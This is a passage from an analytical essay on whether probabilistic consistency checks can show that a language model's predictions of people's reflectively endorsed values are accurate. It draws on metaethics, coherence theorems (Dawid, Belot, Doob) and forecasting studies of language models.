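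Weak evidence can also be biased. Peter Singer has suggested that many moral intuitions come from discarded religions and from customs that once helped a group survive. Knight answers that a person using the method properly will compare her views with those of other societies and look for experiences that counteract the influence of her upbringing. He accepts, however, that little can be done about a prejudice that survives the fullest reflection.

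All these replies concern the judgments people start with, but reflection could also go wrong in sorting them. Hayward (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, grants that evolution probably gave people some true moral beliefs, because altruism and cooperation helped our ancestors. But evolution would also have favoured nepotism, so people start with a mixture of true and false beliefs that reflection has to separate. Reflection selects for coherence, and Hayward sees no reason to think that the moral truth is coherent.

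Logic alone rules out only contradictions, and there may be few of those. "There is a reason to do the most good" and "there is a reason not to lie" can both be true even when doing the most good requires a lie, because reasons can conflict. The suffering of pigs may be a reason to close pig farms, while farmers' livelihoods are a reason to keep them open. Someone who wants a more coherent view may persuade herself that one of these is not a reason. If both are reasons, her view becomes more coherent but less accurate. Scientists also prefer simple, unified theories, but they can check whether this preference has led them to true theories in the past. Hayward argues that their record cannot justify the same preference in ethics.

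Hayward claims only that nobody has ruled out a moral truth full of conflict. The argument is aimed only at non-naturalist realism, the view that moral facts exist whatever anyone thinks and have no effects in the natural world. Hayward suggests that if people keep revising their values to make them coherent, and think this an improvement, they may never have been looking for such facts.

### If correct values are the ones that survive reflection

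Constructivists go further and deny that there are such facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), they hold that if there are truths about what people ought to do, those truths are not fixed by facts independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. In Sharon Street's version, a person's reasons are the ones that follow from her own value judgments once she has made these coherent. This gives Brandt an answer. One coherent set of values is better than another *for Maria* if her own judgments lead to it, and she needs no evidence that it matches anything else.

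On one view, correct values are those that survive coherent reflection. Philosophers usually test this view with Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent Caligula. He wants to torture people for fun, he knows all the relevant facts, and none of his other values gives him reason to stop. If the view is right, his values are correct, and he has good reason to torture people.

Constructivists disagree about what to say. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anyone who values anything at all is committed to valuing humanity, so Caligula must have made a mistake somewhere. Street thinks that reasoning by itself commits people to much less than this. On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on values that she happens to start with, and she accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula would have reason to torture. (The rest of us could still have excellent reasons to stop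 him.)

Caligula resembles Kelly and McGrath's killer, but the killer makes it doubtful that reflection reliably leads to moral truth, while Caligula makes it hard to believe that moral truth is simply whatever reflection leads to. Many people will find Street's conclusion impossible to accept, and they should say that a person's coherent, fully considered values can be wrong. But suppose Street is right that they can't be.

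### The person's coherence and the predictor's

If coherent values are correct values, then consistency checks might seem enough to validate a model's answers, at least for predictions about values. A model that attributes a coherent set of values to Maria would seem to have described her values correctly.

This argument confuses the coherence of Maria's values, which is what Street's theory is about, with the coherence of the model's statements about them, which is all a consistency check measures.

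Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Maria condemning the pig farms and backing a ban after long reflection. A second model assigns this a probability of 0.1 because it predicts that she would restrict her principle to pets. Like the two forecasters of public support for the ban, both models can pass the same checks, and both describe a view that a person could coherently hold. If Maria would end up backing the ban, constructivism implies that backing it is correct for her, but this doesn't make the second model's forecast any more accurate.

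The mistake is easier to see if a model attributes Caligula's values to Maria. Those values are coherent, and on Street's theory they are correct for Caligula, but they are an absurd description of where Maria's reflection leads. Knight makes a similar point about reflective equilibrium, that a set of judgments and principles can cohere perfectly and still be irrelevant if the person reflecting does not hold those judgments. On the constructivist view, what is right for Maria depends on her starting judgments and on what she would do with them. These facts about Maria are outside the model, just as John's guilt was outside the witnesses' reports.

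The two kinds of coherence also differ when Maria herself is inconsistent. She might never settle the matter, and after years of thought might still condemn the farms on some days and defend them on others. A model that predicted this would be correct and one that predicted she would settle on a single view would be wrong, though both would be equally coherent.

Realists think that moral truth does not depend on what anyone would endorse, so on their view a person's considered values can themselves be wrong. A model might correctly predict every detail of what Caligula would endorse on reflection, and those values would still be wrong. Constructivism rules out this kind of error by definition. On either view, a model's predictions can also differ from what the person would endorse, and consistency checks cannot measure that difference.

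DePaul's later work suggests that this gap may be wide. He contrasted two ways of reflecting. In the conservative way, a person revises her views only to remove conflicts, giving up whichever belief she held less firmly. In the radical way, she may change her mind wherever reflection takes her. On the conservative version, he remarked, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest once the starting judgments were known. DePaul and Knight both prefer the radical version, because the conservative one assumes that people start with as much of the moral truth as they will ever have. A person might be converted by reading Marx or Nietzsche, or might see a film about people whose lives are nothing like hers and come to think that she had been unfair to them. If real reflection is like this, a model cannot predict where Maria would end up just by removing conflicts among her present opinions. It also has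 to predict how she would respond to experiences she has not had.

### When a correct predictor fails the checks

A wrong predictor can pass consistency checks. Some checks may also fail a correct one, because they assume that reflection leads to a single set of values.

Rawls allowed that one person might have several possible equilibria and that the course of her reflection could affect which one she reached, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. D. W. Haslett made this an objection to the method, arguing that when two principles conflict, coherence requires a person to give one up but does not settle which. Maria faces a choice of this kind between condemning the farms and narrowing her principle. David Copp objected that people's considered judgments can change while the relevant facts stay the same, so the standard changes too. Some evidence suggests that order matters even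 to experts. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither expertise nor time to reflect reduced the effect.

Suppose that 64% of a public would back the ban after hearing evidence first about the suffering of pigs and then about the livelihoods of farmers, but only 52% would after hearing the same evidence in the opposite order. A correct predictor answers 64% for the first order and 52% for the second. If the tester treats these as two answers to the same question, "How many would back the ban after hearing both sides?", the predictor fails the paraphrase check. A model that answers 58% for both orders passes the check, even though both answers are wrong.

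The question is at fault here, not the rules of probability, because it doesn't state the order in which people hear the evidence. The two orders are different events, and no rule requires the same forecast for both. If a coin toss decides the order, the expected average is 58%, although no public would ever show that level of support.

The two checks based on the structure of reflection are more open to error, because they assume more. The first requires that predicting in stages give the same result as predicting the whole period at once. In the earlier example, a model predicted 60% support after one week and 63% after a second, and it would have failed if it had predicted 70% for both weeks together. But 63% and 70% could both be right if the two processes differ. Two one-week assemblies might each begin with the same briefing and end with a public vote, after which some members would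 be reluctant to change sides. A single two-week assembly might have one briefing, spend the second week on questions that came up in the first, and vote only at the end. The check is valid only if the two stages contain the same process as the longer period, in the same order, and if the description of the public halfway through includes everything that will affect what its members do next.

The repetition check requires that repeating a completed reflection change nothing. This assumes that people can complete their reflection, and perhaps they never can. If Copp's drift never stops, there is no final public for R(∞, x) to describe, and any figure a predictor gives for it is made up. The check can also go wrong if reflection has several stable end points. People at any of them might stay there after hearing the same arguments again in the same order, but move to another after hearing them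 in a new order. A model that predicted this move would be correct, but the check would count its prediction as a contradiction.

It is unclear how much order effects matter here. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that a person who learns about these effects can allow for them, and T. M. Scanlon holds that if two equilibria are equally well justified, the right response is pluralism about values. We also can't infer from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results what very long reflection would do. It might wear order effects away, or it might build on whichever argument came first. Testers can specify the order, or ask for the range of outcomes and the probability of each. Their checks would then be sound but would apply to narrower questions. The broader question, "What would people endorse after long reflection?", might have no single correct answer.

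### If truths about value do not form a system

A more general reason to expect consistency to help with values is that it helps with almost everything else. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that true things are all connected in a fairly simple web that lies do not fit into. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, explains how this would help language models, whose training text has gaps and mistakes. A model that had learned enough of these connections could infer what was missing and detect what did not fit.

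One of his illustrations is a noughts-and-crosses grid with a single cross in it. Anyone who knows that the cross is not in the top or bottom row, and is not at the right-hand end of the middle row, can work out that it is not in the right-hand column. Nobody needs to tell them. In another, a detective listens to witnesses who have agreed on a false story. The more detailed their story is, the more likely it is to contradict something that the detective has already established, and then it unravels. (The detective does need to have established something. Without that, this is the isolated system of the earlier objection.)

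Queloz doubts that models can count on truths about value fitting together as truths about geography do. He draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who think that there are several distinct values, that some of them conflict by their nature, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict. Two conflicting beliefs about where Paris is can't both be true, but it can be true both that honesty is a reason to tell a friend the truth and that kindness is a reason to lie. A person who decides to lie may rightly go on regretting it, which would make little sense if honesty had turned out not to matter.

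This means that a language model cannot reliably infer missing truths about value from the ones it has learned, or treat a conflict as a sign that something it learned is false. Queloz criticises a method that extracts moral requirements from a model and then filters them for consistency, because if the true requirements conflict, the filter distorts what the model was supposed to represent. He is more favourable to Kaleido, a system that Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described in 2024. Given lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido lists considerations such as honesty and the friend's well-being, and scores how relevant each one is and whether it supports or opposes the lie. This keeps the conflict visible, but Queloz thinks it does not restore the model's ability to go beyond its data.

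All this depends on pluralism, which is disputed. Utilitarians think that every apparent conflict is a matter of weighing amounts of a single value, and Kantians deny that genuine moral obligations ever conflict. But even if the pluralists are right, Queloz's argument applies only partly to a predictor of reflective endorsement. Such a predictor makes statements about people, and facts about what Maria would endorse are facts about the world, like facts about Paris, so the rules of probability apply to these statements whether or not her values form a system. "Maria would think that honesty counts against the lie" and "Maria would think that kindness counts in favour of it" are consistent, and a tester who scored them as a contradiction would penalise the model for reporting her values accurately.

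If no single principle underlies Maria's values, the predictor loses a way of filling gaps. A model that had learned such a principle could work out what she would say about cases she had never considered. But if her values are separate concerns, her choice between honesty and kindness, or between pigs and farmers, depends on which matters more to her in that situation. Queloz argues that only the person herself can make this judgment. A model might still predict it, for instance from her past choices, but could not deduce it from a list of the things she values.

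## Which errors pass every consistency check?

A consistency check exposes a model's error about Maria, or about a whole public, only if the error makes the model's answers conflict with each other. For example, suppose a model leans towards yes and adds 0.1 to every probability. If the right answers are 0.60 for W (a majority for the ban after a week's discussion) and 0.40 for its negation, the model gives 0.70 and 0.50. These add up to 1.20 instead of 1, so the model fails the negation check.

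A model that answers 0.5 to every question does much better, although its answers carry no information. Paleka and colleagues point out that it passes their negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. It also passes four more of their ten checks, because equal answers cannot break the Consequence rule or any of three rules about "and" and "or". A tester who used only these seven checks would therefore accept the model. It fails the conditional probability check, because it gives 0.5 to W and L both being true (L is the majority after very long reflection), while the check requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It also fails a three-claim version of that check, and a rule that the probability of "W or L" must equal the probability of W plus the probability of "L but not W".

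### Changing the outcomes instead of the answers

Both of those models distort each answer separately. No check of the probability rules will detect an error that instead distorts the outcomes from which the answers come. The examples below use invented numbers, and real models may err in messier ways.

Let E be the claim that, after very long reflection, most UK adults would think eating animals is wrong, and let B be the claim that, after the same reflection, they would back a ban on factory farming. Either could be true without the other. People might decide that eating animals is wrong but leave the choice to each person, or they might ban factory farms and go on eating meat from better ones. Suppose the column of true probabilities below is the best forecast anyone could make on today's evidence. A biased model triples the probabilities of the two outcomes in which E holds, then divides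 all four probabilities by their new total, 1.4, so that they again add up to 1.

| Outcome | True probability | Weight after tripling E | Biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3/14 = 0.21 |
| E but not B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3/14 = 0.21 |
| B but not E | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3/14 = 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5/14 = 0.36 |

The model's probability for E is 6/14, or 0.43, when it should be 0.20. It passes the negation check because its probability for "not E" is 8/14, and the two sum to 1. It passes the conditional check exactly because its probability for B given E is 1/2, and 6/14 × 1/2 = 3/14, which is its probability for both E and B. It also passes the expected-evidence check exactly because its probability for B given "not E" is 3/8, and 6/14 × 1/2 + 8/14 × 3/8 = 6/14, which is its overall probability for B.

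*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) defines a coherent forecast as one whose answers all come from a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes. Any set of outcome probabilities qualifies if none is negative and they add up to 1. With two claims there are four outcomes, so three probabilities can be chosen freely and the fourth is whatever brings the total to 1. With ten claims there are 1,024 outcomes and 1,023 free choices. The checks test whether the model's answers to compound questions follow from these probabilities, but they don't otherwise restrict the probabilities themselves.

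The tripled weight also has the same effect as evidence for E. By Bayes' theorem, a forecaster who held the true probabilities would move to the biased ones after learning of a finding three times as likely if E is true as if it is false. The biased model gives the same answers as that forecaster, even though no one has made such a finding.

If the same distortion affects every question about reflection, it produces uniform drift, a systematic bias that moves all the predicted outcomes towards one outlook while keeping their relations intact. For example, if a model triples the weight of every outcome in which concern for animals prevails, its forecasts for bans on fur, zoos, angling and farms may all rise. The forecasts will still be consistent, and they will also support one another.

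Overconfidence can pass or fail the checks depending on where it enters. Suppose a model starts from the true probabilities and squares the odds in each answer separately. The odds against E are 4 to 1, so they become 16 to 1, and "not E" gets 0.94 instead of 0.80. If E is false, the odds against B are 5 to 3, so they become 25 to 9, and "not B" gets 0.74. The odds that people accept neither claim are even, so that answer stays at 0.50. The model still passes the negation check, but it fails the conditional check because 0.94 × 0.74 is 0.69, not 0.50.

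Suppose instead that the model squares the four outcome probabilities and divides each square by the sum of the squares. "Not E" again gets 0.94, the odds against B if E is false are again 25 to 9, and "neither" gets 0.69. This model passes. It differs from the previous one mainly in moving "neither", the only one of the three answers that was right, away from its true probability to make it consistent with the two wrong answers.

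A model can even get everything backwards. If it replaces each answer with 1 minus that answer, it gives 0.8 to E and 0.9 to "E and B", which breaks the Consequence rule because the second claim implies the first. But if it swaps each outcome with its opposite, giving 0.5 to "E and B", 0.3 to "E but not B" and 0.1 to each of the others, then E gets 0.8, B gets 0.6, and every rule holds. (Theorems about contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for consistent answers inside a model, turn on a similar freedom.)

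### A wrong end point

The two checks based on the structure of reflection concern where reflection leads, but they cannot distinguish a right end point from a wrong one.

Let v be the percentage of a public that backs the ban, and suppose a model predicts that reflection of depth t will move it to

R(t, v) = a + (v − a)e^(−t).

The factor e^(−t) is 1 when t is 0 and shrinks towards 0 as t grows, so the public starts at v and approaches a. That makes a the model's forecast of where reflection ends. If the public first reflects to depth s and then continues for a further t, the model predicts

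R(t, R(s, v)) = a + (a + (v − a)e^(−s) − a)e^(−t) = a + (v − a)e^(−(s + t)) = R(s + t, v).

It predicts this for the whole period at once, whatever the value of a. The repetition check also holds, because R(∞, v) is a and a public already at a stays there.

Suppose two models both start from the UK's 56%. One has an end point of 80 and predicts 71.2% at depth 1 and 76.8% at depth 2. The other has an end point of 30 and predicts 39.6% and 33.5% at the same depths. Both models pass every consistency check, even though their predictions conflict on whether reflection favours the ban at all.

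Any model in which a public's next small step depends only on its current level of support will pass the stage check, whether or not it uses the exponential formula. A model can therefore be right about the early stages and wrong about the end. The earlier forecasts of 60% after one week and 63% after two fit a curve that closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 72% each week. Another model could predict the same curve up to 63%, but with growth then slowing so sharply that support never passes 64%. If both weeks turned out as predicted, the two models would have equally good records and equally consistent answers, but their predictions of the final result would differ by 8 points.

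### A consideration missing from every answer

Omissions are harder to picture because a missing consideration doesn't produce an odd-looking number. The model discussed earlier gave L an overall probability of 0.70. Suppose there is an even chance that very long reflection would turn up a strong argument against the ban that nobody has yet made, and call this discovery C. The probability of L is only 0.30 if C happens and the model's 0.70 if it doesn't, so the correct forecast is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.50.

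The model gives the answers that would be correct if C were certain not to happen. Probabilities that all rest on one assumption obey the same rules as any others, so its answers are coherent. (In terms of the earlier construction, it has given a weight of zero to every outcome that includes C.)

A tester who thought of C could sometimes catch this omission. If the model gave C a probability of 0.5 and L a probability of 0.30 given C, the expected-evidence check would require 0.50 for L, and the model's 0.70 would fail. But the model might consistently give C a probability of zero. More likely, nobody would ask about C, because nobody has made the argument. The omission is then a shared blind spot, an error or omission common to all the people and models being compared, which could include other models that learned from the same text.

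### How much repairing an inconsistency can gain

Inconsistency is still harmful. Anyone who finds a model's answers inconsistent can improve them by a known, guaranteed amount without learning anything new about the world.

Suppose two outcomes exclude each other and one of them must happen, and a model gives them 0.5 and 0.7. Adding up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the results, without averaging them as the Brier score does, gives a penalty of

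(0.5 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)² = 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74

if the first outcome happens, and 0.34 if the other one does. The nearest consistent pair is 0.4 and 0.6. Its penalty is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 in one case and 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 in the other. The repair gains 0.02 whatever happens. It also leaves nearly all of the error in place if the first outcome occurs, when it has moved that outcome's probability the wrong way.

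Plotting the pair of probabilities as a point on a graph shows why the gain is certain. The two possible results are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the consistent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The point (0.5, 0.7) is off that line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line, (0.4, 0.6), brings it closer to both ends. Any further move along the line brings it closer to one end but farther from the other, so whether that move helps depends on the outcome.

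Bruno de Finetti, whose work founded much of this theory, investigated it for squared error, and Dennis Lindley extended the result to a broader class of penalties in 1982. Predd and colleagues prove a general version for continuous proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her lowest expected penalty by stating the probability she really holds. (Squared gaps have this property. With plain gaps, someone who thinks a claim 0.6 likely would do better on average by announcing 0.65.) The theorem has two parts:

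- for every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one with a lower penalty in every possible outcome;
- for a coherent forecast, no different forecast does at least as well in every possible outcome.

The proof also shows that, for squared error, moving to the nearest coherent forecast lowers the penalty by at least the squared distance moved, which here is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The reduction can be larger. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to another that must happen if the first does. Moving both to 0.75 lowers the penalty by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, but by 0.48 if only the second happens. No change to that forecast can guarantee a reduction of more than 0.08. When a forecast is nearly coherent, the guaranteed reduction is close to zero.

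Paleka and colleagues score inconsistency by treating the model's probabilities as prices and calculating the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. A model that gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation scores about 0.01, and one that gives 0.5 and 0.7 scores about 0.04. A coherent model scores zero because no set of bets against it guarantees a profit. A trader who knew something about the subject might still make a lot of money from a coherent model, but the score doesn't account for such knowledge.

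For the model that tripled the weight of E, the guaranteed gain is zero. If the true probabilities are as supposed, its penalty on E and B together averages 0.45, while a correct forecaster's averages 0.40. That difference is more than twice the gain from repairing 0.5 and 0.7, and no consistency check can recover any of it. By the second part of the theorem, neither the model nor the correct forecaster can have the lower penalty in every outcome. If people come to accept both claims, the biased model's penalty is 0.65 and the correct forecaster's is 1.00; if they accept neither, the penalties are 0.37 and 0.20.

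### Certain of being right in the long run

Outcomes could expose a bias that consistency checks miss, and some theorems seem to imply that a coherent forecaster who sees enough outcomes will end up right. One of the best known concerns calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's result before making the next forecast must be certain that she will be well calibrated.

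If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, and the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3, she believes the gap between result and forecast will be 0.7 with probability 0.3 and −0.3 with probability 0.7, which averages zero. The same is true every day, whatever has happened before, so she expects the gaps to cancel out over time. Dawid's theorem makes this exact for test days picked by any rule that uses only what she knew the day before, such as every Monday or every day after rain. If the number of chosen days grows without limit, she must believe with probability 1 that the difference between her average forecast and the actual proportion of rainy days among them shrinks to zero.

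By Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster must assign probability 1 to being well calibrated, but that probability is only the forecaster's own belief. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and so must be certain of perfect calibration. Kadane expected that within a few days something would happen that the person had thought impossible. Asking a coherent model whether its forecasts will be well calibrated is like asking this person about the weather, because the reply is just another of the model's answers.

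Dawid saw the theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum is as likely to exceed as not, and that over many days the maximum exceeds it 80% of the time. If she is coherent, she must treat this as a freak run and still believe that the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding the temperature she names. Most people would advise her to adjust her later forecasts in light of her record, but then she would no longer be following the probabilities she began with, which Dawid counted as incoherent. He thought she should adjust them anyway, and treat her own probabilities as tentatively as a statistical system somebody else had built, though he admitted there was no guarantee that her forecasts would improve.

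He left open whether some coherent set of probabilities could fully account for its own record and so avoid the conflict. Oakes (1985) showed that none can. A forecaster who corrects a real bias may therefore have to give answers inconsistent with her earlier ones, and a consistency check that compared her forecasts before and after would count the correction against her.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

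Joseph Doob had proved a related theorem in 1953, about convergence to the truth rather than calibration. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) sets out its conditions. A coherent forecaster starts with probabilities for every possible sequence of data and updates them by Bayes' theorem as the data arrive. For any hypothesis that the whole sequence would settle, she must assign probability 1 to her forecasts converging to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false.

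Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, thinks this certainty is a fault ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). His argument applies fairly well to questions about reflection. An endless reflection could be recorded as a sequence with a 1 for each year in which most people back the ban and a 0 for every other year. No finite part of the record can show whether opinion will eventually settle for good, because a majority that has lasted a thousand years could still break up.

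A forecaster is open-minded about the question if, whatever she has seen so far, some further years would lead her to think it at least as likely as not that opinion will settle, and others would lead her to think it less likely than not. Some records will mislead such a forecaster for ever. One such record starts with years that lead her to expect opinion to settle, continues with years from a record in which it never does until she changes her mind, then keeps opinion constant until she changes her mind back, and so on without end. Belot proves that records that mislead an open-minded forecaster in this way are typical, and that those that do not are negligible by comparison. Yet she must give probability zero to meeting a record that misleads her. Belot argues that she should be allowed some doubt.

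The same argument applies to calibration. If it snows on every day when a forecaster gives snow a probability below one half, and on no other day, her forecasts are badly calibrated. Belot shows that every coherent forecaster is badly calibrated on typical sequences, yet is again certain that she is not.

"Typical" here is a topological term and doesn't depend on how probable anyone thinks the sequences are. Belot notes that a set can be overwhelmingly large in this sense and still have a probability of zero. Defenders of the theorems can therefore deny that typical failures are worth worrying about. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, a direct reply to Belot, argues instead that most of the worry goes away if the theorems are read as being about a very large but finite number of observations. According to *Pride and Probability*, convergence is topologically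 typical for several natural classes of problem, though any sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it is not.

Adam Elga questioned the mathematics behind the certainty. Doob's theorem assumes countable additivity, which means that the probability of at least one of infinitely many mutually exclusive possibilities occurring is the sum of their individual probabilities. De Finetti's notion of coherence requires this only for finitely many. As Gong and colleagues recount, Elga described a forecaster who meets the weaker requirement and gives probability 1 to never converging on the truth about a certain hypothesis. So coherence alone does not require forecasters to be arrogantly certain that they will converge on the truth.

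Gong and colleagues doubt that this forecaster is modest in any useful sense. In Elga's example, she is sure to become certain about the hypothesis, and has a probability of 1 of being certain of something false. When that happens, she can't tell that her certainty is false, and she acts as she would if it were true. Her earlier admission that she might be deceived doesn't affect what she does. Elga's reply defends coherence against Belot's charge, but it doesn't help us find out whether a coherent forecaster is mistaken.

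### Theorems that need incoming data

All these theorems concern forecasters who keep receiving relevant data. Doob's theorem covers only hypotheses that the full sequence of data would settle. Belot gives a simple example that it doesn't cover. Someone hears the results of endless tosses of a coin and has to work out whether it favours heads or tails, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but never the denomination, because the results are equally likely for all three denominations.

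Forecasts of very long reflection may have the same problem as the denomination example. Two models could make the same predictions for every opinion poll and week-long assembly that anyone will ever hold, while one predicts an end point of 80 and the other predicts 30. The results would then be equally likely under both models, so no number of them would favour either. Data could help if the models disagreed about how shorter and longer reflection are connected in a way that affected early results, but coherence does not require this.

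Another theorem, by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, concerns two forecasters who see the same data but start with different probabilities, P and Q. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* states the condition under which they come to agree. If every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, then their forecasts of all the remaining data become almost identical, with probability 1 according to Q. If the condition holds in both directions, both forecasters are certain that this will happen. They come to agree only about the rest of the data, so two forecasters of the coin might predict every future toss alike and still disagree about whether it is a dime.

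Coherent forecasters who see the same limited evidence can move further apart. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe two polling experts and an election with four candidates, two from each party. The experts initially give the first party chances of 5/12 and 7/12 of winning. Then both learn who has won the primaries. One considers the first party's winner its weaker candidate and lowers the party's chance to 1/3. The other considers the same person the strongest candidate in the race and raises it to 2/3, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Nielsen and Stewart also find that, under a somewhat weaker condition than Blackwell and Dubins's, a forecaster must be certain that the two will either reach consensus or polarise as the data accumulate, but need not be certain which.

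The case without feedback matters most here, because nobody will report the result of a very long reflection. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed what a coherent person should expect in that case. She may regard a set of events as interchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to her. If she doesn't learn the results as she goes, she expects to be well calibrated on those events only if she also regards them as independent.

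That condition is unlikely to hold for predictions about considered values. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to each of a hundred claims about what people would conclude about animals, and all of them depend on whether reflection makes people care more about other species. Nearly all the claims are true if it does, and nearly all are false if it doesn't. A coherent model that represented this dependence would give 0.70 to nearly all of them being true and 0.30 to nearly all being false, so it would not predict that about 70 will be true. It could not correct itself, because it would never receive information about which outcome was right.

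The table lists the errors discussed so far, with the checks that can catch them.

| Error | Checks that catch it |
|---|---|
| Random variation between answers | Negation and paraphrase, if the variation exceeds the slack allowed |
| Adding 0.1 to every answer | Negation |
| Answering 0.5 to everything | Conditional probability |
| Squaring the odds in each answer separately | Conditional probability |
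| Replacing each answer with 1 minus that answer | Consequence |
| Predicting one result in stages and another all at once | Successive stages, if both describe the same process |
| Predicting further change after reflection is complete | Repetition, if reflection has a single end point |
| Omitting a consideration that the tester knows about | Expected evidence, if the model takes the consideration into account when asked about it |
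| Omitting a consideration that the tester also omits | None |
| Giving one outlook too much weight in every outcome | None |
| Squaring the outcome probabilities and rescaling them | None |
| Swapping every outcome with its opposite | None |
| Predicting the wrong end point for reflection | None |
| Misjudging how a week's discussion bears on very long reflection | None |

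## Do more consistent models make more accurate predictions?

A model can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong, but that doesn't tell us how often this happens with real models. Consistency might be a useful sign of accuracy if the models that contradict themselves least also tend to forecast best. Testing this requires questions with known answers, so researchers have used news events, share prices and quiz questions, not the results of very long reflection.

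### Comparing models

Paleka and colleagues measured both consistency and accuracy in 2024. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions were about events that could not have been in the models' training data. They tested 15 set-ups of language models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Some answered immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

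Each forecaster received a Brier score for accuracy and an inconsistency score, the trader's guaranteed profit described earlier. For a claim P and its negation, this profit is

−2 ln( √(F(P) × (1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P)) × F(not P)) ).

Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is 0.1 away from 1, the same gap as for the earlier pair of 0.5 and 0.6. They score 0.057 instead of 0.01 because a gap of 0.1 changes the odds far more when a probability is close to 0 or 1. All ten checks use the same unit, so their results can be added.

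The table gives the correlation between the two scores across forecasters. Lower is better on both, so a positive number means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Three-claim conditional | The same rule with a third claim added | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | F(P and Q) lies within the limits that F(P) and F(Q) set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
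| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same event, same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | F(P) is the weighted average of F(P given Q) and F(P given not Q) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | F(P or Q) lies within the limits that F(P) and F(Q) set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
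| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paleka and colleagues tried a second measure of inconsistency. They treated each forecast as if the model had simulated the event 400 times and counted how often it happened, then calculated how surprising the contradiction would be. On that measure, the overall correlations rise to 0.85 and 0.66.

The conditional check correlated well with accuracy on both sets of questions. Negation, the simplest check, correlated reasonably well on one set, but its correlation on the other had the wrong sign (−0.36). That is probably not a real effect. Paleka and colleagues excluded any forecaster that did worse than answering 0.5 to every question, which left at most 14. With 14 forecasters, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and most of the lower correlations in the table are too weak to meet that threshold.

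One pattern in the news column may be more than chance. The three checks with the highest correlations there are the two conditional checks and "But", which are exactly the three that a model fails if it answers 0.5 to everything. A check that an uninformative model can pass is unlikely to be good at finding informed ones. (The pattern does not hold for the questions from forecasting sites, where "But" managed only 0.20.)

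Paleka and colleagues warn that part of the correlation may exist because more capable models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. They also correlated the forecasters' accuracy with their error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, and got 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for questions from the news. Consistency had a somewhat stronger correlation with accuracy on both sets, so it may measure something specific to forecasting, though the sample is too small to be sure.

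If a general skill produces both consistency and accuracy, the correlation should hold only on questions where that skill produces accuracy. A model trained on thousands of election reports may have learned both the arithmetic that keeps its forecasts consistent and how to judge the candidates. There are no reports on what people concluded after a century of reflection, so a model could apply the same arithmetic to that question without comparable knowledge. A correlation across models also cannot reveal a bias they all share. If every model overestimated support for a ban on factory farming by 20 points, the most consistent model might still be the most accurate, but it would be wrong by a wide margin.

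### Newer models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models on share prices. Each model saw 60 days of a share's returns and then estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. It answered each question in a separate session. In one case, a model put the probability of a small fall at 0.4000, a small rise at 0.3833, and one or the other at 0.8167. A trader could buy the first two bets for 0.7833, sell the third for 0.8167, and keep the difference of 0.0334 whatever the share did. A program searched the answers to all 14 questions about each share for the most profitable combination of such bets. This tested everything that coherence requires of those answers, whereas Paleka and colleagues had tested selected rules.

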